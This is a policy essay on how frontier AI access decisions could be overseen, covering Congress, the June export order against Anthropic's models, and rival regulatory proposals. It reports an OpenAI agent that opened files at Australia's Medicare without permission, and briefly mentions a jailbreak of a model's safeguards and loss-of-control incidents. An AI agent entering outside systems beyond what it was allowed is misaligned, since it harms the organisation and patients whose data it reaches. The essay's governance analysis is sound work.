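Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August about the June order, the limited release of GPT-5.6 and the new framework. They asked the administration to provide within 30 days an unclassified explanation of its policy on limiting access, with a classified annex if necessary. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their warning that companies and governments may turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process can suddenly interrupt American ones. The senators also wanted Congress to put the review process into law.

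The administration hasn't publicly answered the letter. One signatory, Mark Warner, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which can receive classified briefings. Since he still had to ask what the policy was, the administration had probably not explained it fully in private either.

Hearings have produced more information. In July, for example, Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee about the evaluation behind the June order. But a witness can describe an evaluation without handing it over, and members can't judge its quality from his description.

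Congress has a stronger tool for overseeing export controls. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the department must give information it obtains under the act to a responsible committee if either the chair or the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, requests it. Senator Elizabeth Warren invoked a statutory power in July to demand information on the enforcement of chip controls against China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). A similar request could cover Anthropic's dealings with the department in June, but none is publicly known. Members who receive confidential information generally can't publish it unless the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest.

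The act also requires the department to notify Congress before it amends its export regulations. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic affected hundreds of millions of users but didn't amend the regulations, so the notice rule didn't apply.

The executive order imposes no similar duties. Hickok points out that it requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. A committee could ask the office to investigate anyway, but the auditors might struggle to see the NSA's part of the process.

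Congress could write access rules into law, but by early December it had not codified either the framework or the June order. The House's Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department more power by extending export controls to remote use. Without added safeguards, the act would remove Anthropic's best legal argument and leave the limits on judicial review in place.

Oversight may become tougher in January, when Democrats take power in Congress, as CBS News reports. Committee chairs could subpoena the framework and the 28 partner messages. The administration could again claim presidential privilege, and by the time a court settled the dispute, the models might no longer be at the frontier.

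### When the company tells officials late

All these checks depend on the government having the information that others want, but after an accident the developer may be the only one who has it.

In June an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the intrusion and between 10 and 40 days after finding out.

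Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or by Medicare, would have shortened the first delay, because OpenAI couldn't report the intrusion before noticing it. The second delay was at least partly under OpenAI's control. The company may have needed some of that time to establish which files the agent had opened and whether any data had left the system, but it could have sent a provisional warning first. Medicare's staff could then have preserved their logs, closed the route the agent had used and looked for other intruders.

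Australian privacy law generally gives an organisation up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach of personal information it holds. That period starts when the organisation has reason to suspect a breach, so a public body that nobody has told can easily miss the problem, and patients find out even later than the body does.

Australia already had a trusted access partnership with OpenAI, but this evidently didn't guarantee a quick warning. Pre-release reviews would not have helped either, because they examine what a model can do before launch and can't detect an intrusion months later. Anthropic's reporting commitments from June are mainly to American officials. If an agent enters a foreign government's systems, that government would still depend on the developer or the US government to warn it.

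## Proposals for answerable access decisions

In 2026, AI companies, researchers and the White House all proposed ways to make decisions about frontier models easier to check. They differ most on whether officials should be able to stop a release. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), published five days after the June export order, observed that Washington was now able and willing to stop a model from spreading, but had no clear answer on who should decide, what evidence should be enough or how the public would know the decision was justified.

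### Anthropic's power to block, with limits

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's letter shut down its newest models. The company wants governments to be able to block or deter dangerous releases. It repeated this when it protested against the letter, but said the power should come from a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

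The framework covers developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would publish its test results with each major release, and a risk report every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted versions, use the developer's best models and publish its own review, including its view of whether the redactions were appropriate.

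A government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the model, even with its safeguards.

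The remedies range from fines to a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic suggests several limits on the agency, which lawmakers could combine. The agency might have to ask a court for every remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could act first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike and could not act on its own assessment of the risk.

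That last limit gives the evaluator great influence, because officials who saw a danger the evaluator had missed could not act on it. Developers would also be tempted to hire lenient evaluators. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

### OpenAI's compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through provision by provision. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough staff and expertise. It could recommend changes but not block the release, and the developer would publish the findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

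Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, accepts that this avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. But when CAISI was overloaded, it would miss its deadlines and the models would come out anyway, weakening the requirement. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. The blueprint also preserves liability for severe harm, though a lawsuit would not undo that harm.

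On 21 October, OpenAI published a second blueprint, for cyber defenders. In it, OpenAI asks governments to place security duties on developers, services that host models, companies that build products with them, and users. The duty on hosts could matter most for open-weight models, since the company that runs a copy may be the only one able to see how customers use it.

### Outside assessors and published criteria

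The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would keep Executive Order 14409 but change how officials apply it. The paper objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It also objects that the order sets no criteria for trusted partners.

Under one proposal, the Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors, but agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision on access. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function they perform.

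These centres do research that neither the government nor private firms can do well alone. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report, says that 12 federal agencies sponsor 42 of them. The federation suggests centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and do not rely on AI developers for money. However, a centre that gets most of its work from the Pentagon, its sponsor, would be an awkward judge of a company the Pentagon is fighting in court. An Energy Department laboratory would be more independent of the Pentagon.

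Publishing the criteria for access would require no new law and would help soonest. A security firm that officials kept off an access list could at least argue that it met the criteria.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) goes further. It would give federal agencies six months to publish a scale of hazard levels for AI models, with required safeguards at each level, much like the biosafety levels for laboratories. Developers would then have the published standard they lacked in June. Federal examiners would also work inside the leading developers, as they do inside large banks.

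In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) also want evaluators inside the laboratories, but free to publish their safety findings. Officials could suspend dangerous work until independently reviewed evidence supported resuming it. They write that "uncertainty cannot automatically count as permission", which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's deadline rule.

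### The White House Accord and the task force

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September leaves decisions with the companies. An internal team and an outside auditor check each company's technical controls and report to a board committee. Business Standard reports that the accord names no common auditor or test method, so two companies could pass audits that examined different things. The signatories are to meet regularly to agree on standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says Congress may eventually need to turn it into law.

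The accord doesn't require officials to explain their own decisions, so it would not have helped Anthropic in June and would not help a hospital that wants early access.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force may recommend something stronger, such as the incident reporting rule it was considering in November. The Medicare intrusion shows why the details of such a rule matter. Anthropic's framework sets a 15-day reporting limit, counted from discovery, but only for a short list of "critical safety incidents", such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control that injures someone. An incident in which an agent opened files at a foreign health insurer might not qualify. Even if it did, the developer would report to its own government's agency, which would then have to warn the insurer.

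OpenAI's June blueprint refers to incidents "involving deployed models", which might have excluded the break-in at Hugging Face because one of the models involved was unreleased. Cilluffo and Sellers's proposal, which best fits the Medicare case, is that developers should warn the affected organisations as well as the government, and preserve the evidence.

Writing the definition could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents it covers. The Force could avoid some of this delay by starting with a narrow, easily recognised event, such as an agent entering an outside organisation's systems without permission.

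### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union already has a power much like the one Anthropic wants. When the European Commission asks for access to a model under the AI Act, it must give its reasons and set a deadline. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The developer has a right to be heard before it is fined and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

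The act concerns risks to people in the EU, leaves national security to the member states, and doesn't cover decisions about who gets a model early.

American states have focused on requiring developers to disclose and check their own work. California's SB 53 is already in force, with its own definitions and penalties. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. An audit can show whether a company follows its own safety rules, but a company with weak rules can pass and still release a dangerous model.

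OpenAI wants Congress to base a national law on these state laws and then override state rules on the same risks. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strict as the strongest measures in its own framework. The federal tests OpenAI has in mind don't exist yet. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state rules before a federal replacement is working, there could be a period with no working rules at either level.

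The table compares four of the designs. For Anthropic, it assumes the version in which the agency must go to court.

| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's June blueprint | White House Accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A court, at an agency's request | The developer, after CAISI's test | The company | The Commission |
| On what evidence? | The developer's reports and an independent evaluation | CAISI's evaluation | Internal checks and an outside audit | Documents and the Commission's own evaluation |
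| Who gives reasons? | The agency, which must prove a violation | The developer, in its response to the findings | The auditor and internal team, to the board | The Commission, to the developer |
| How long does it take? | An emergency restriction ends after a set period unless a court upholds it | CAISI has a fixed deadline, after which release is allowed | Companies set up teams and auditors by 31 December | The Commission sets a deadline in each request |
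| Is there an appeal? | Yes, with fast review by a court | Not needed, since CAISI can't block | No, since nobody issues an order | Yes, to the EU's courts |
| What is public? | Test results, risk reports and the evaluator's review | CAISI's findings and the response | Up to the company | No duty to publish the evaluation |

### Objections to a power to block

Testing a model before release delays defenders' access to it. A 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the lead that UK AISI measures for closed models over open-weight ones. More money might shorten the wait. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, but Khan expects the main shortage to be in experts, whom the laboratories can pay far more. Congress can also limit delay by setting a deadline, but it then has to decide what happens if officials miss it. Automatic release would protect the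 developer but expose the public to a model that officials haven't finished reviewing.

**Capture by large firms.** DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that government control would let through only a small number of models. Anthropic's size thresholds partly address this by exempting small companies. But a small company may one day train a dangerous model cheaply, and Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may then make more sense.

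Khan warns that under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its tests together with the firms it was testing and would have to hire from them. Whoever designs the tests largely decides what counts as dangerous, even if the law looks neutral. Khan would let the companies contribute but leave the final wording to CAISI, and asks why the government shouldn't do the assessments itself when there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessments would avoid relying on auditors who depend on the companies' fees, but would give more power to the departments that buy and restrict the models.

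**Losing ground to China.** Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins". A review that delays American releases costs the companies sales and keeps new tools from their customers. But it need not stop them from training the next model, so it probably affects the research race less than the market. Restrictions without clear rules may do more damage by pushing other countries to develop their own models or turn to less restrictive suppliers.

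A related objection is that blocking one strong model may achieve little. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI's Sasha Baker says attackers can already do real harm with capable mid-tier systems. This is a good argument for blocking rarely, but a weaker argument against blocking a model that can do something no available model can.

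The June order showed that the government can block access without a new law, but all three objections rest on the assumption that it cannot. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* predicts that such interventions will become more frequent as models improve. A company would be better off under a law that sets written conditions and involves a judge than receiving another letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

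### The June case under two designs

Suppose that Congress had passed either Anthropic's framework or OpenAI's June blueprint before Fable 5 came out, and that the agency in charge had enough staff.

| Date | What happened | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's June blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | The government and others tested Fable's safeguards | Anthropic prepares its test results for publication, and an independent evaluator reviews its latest risk report | CAISI completes a compulsory evaluation, and Anthropic publishes the findings with its response |
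| 11 June | Amazon warned the White House of a jailbreak | The agency asks an independent evaluator to check the claim | CAISI checks the claim and recommends a fix |
| 12 June | Commerce barred foreign access, and both models went offline | Both models stay online unless the evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe | Both models stay online unless Anthropic withdraws them |
| 13–30 June | The two sides negotiated, and Commerce lifted the controls in stages | If the agency sues, a judge hears both sides | Anthropic improves its filter and reports what it did |

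Under Anthropic's framework, Amazon's report alone would not have been enough to restrict Fable. Amazon could not have served as the independent evaluator because it is an investor in Anthropic. An independent evaluator would probably have found no catastrophic risk, since CAISI later judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The agency would also have had to explain why it was restricting Fable but not GPT-5.5, which gave the same help in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had in fact given it only verbal evidence.

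The framework suits Anthropic's side of the dispute well. The company published it before the order, but officials had reportedly threatened export controls around the start of June, so Anthropic may have written it with that threat in mind.

OpenAI's blueprint would have led to much the same outcome in a simpler way. Nobody could have forced Fable offline, and Anthropic would probably have built the same filter. UK AISI could have continued its tests under either design, and foreign engineers could have kept working.

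If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, Anthropic's design could have stopped Fable, but only after an evaluator confirmed the danger, which might have taken days. OpenAI's design would have left the decision to Dario Amodei, who had declined to withdraw the model. Anthropic's design is better for a real emergency, and would be better still if the agency could suspend a model for a few days while the evaluator worked.

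Neither design covers the suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The suspicion concerns a customer rather than the model's safeguards and fits none of Anthropic's four violations, so officials would still have needed export law or a private warning. A new statute would also change little if the Commerce Department could keep sending letters under the old one, so Congress would have to say which route officials must use.

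### Secrecy with someone watching

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take more control of frontier AI whatever critics want, because the security risks are real. He argues for finding security measures that distribute some power as well as concentrating it. Other areas of national security already have several tools for this.

Reviewers with security clearances can read evidence that the affected company can't. Since 2015 the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has had a panel of outside lawyers with clearances, whom it can ask to argue in important cases. In June a similar reviewer could have read the intelligence about China and told a judge whether it justified cutting off every foreign user. But reviewers usually can't discuss secret evidence with the company, whose engineers might spot an error in it. A technical assessor of the kind the Federation of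 American Scientists proposes could catch some of those errors.

An inspector general is a watchdog inside a department or agency who can read its classified files and reports to both its head and Congress. The Pentagon, the NSA and the Commerce Department each have one. An inspector general could compare every organisation that officials approved or rejected for early access and look for favouritism, without publishing the names. The review would come after the access decisions, and inspectors general can recommend changes but not order them. They are also vulnerable to dismissal. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

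Delayed publication suits secrets that lose their value over time. Anthropic's framework would have developers mark each redaction and say what kind of information they removed, and Khan would also have them give the regulator a confidential full copy. The same could apply to officials. The Commerce Department could have published its reasons in July, once Anthropic's new filter blocked the method in Amazon's report. The law would need to set a date, since officials could otherwise keep putting off publication.

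An order can also expire unless officials give reasons for renewing it. When an American federal court restrains someone without hearing from them first, the order lasts at most 14 days, and the judge must record the reasons for extending it. Similarly, when the Commerce Department temporarily bars a company from exporting, the order normally lasts up to 180 days, and the department must justify a renewal. The department's letter to Anthropic had no such limit.

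A 14-day limit would have expired on 26 June, so Fable's users would have regained access at most five days sooner. The larger benefit would have been a written explanation two weeks after the shutdown, which Anthropic could have answered and Congress could have read.

Renewal can become routine, however. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. To prevent this, Congress could let officials issue the first order alone but require a judge to approve any renewal.
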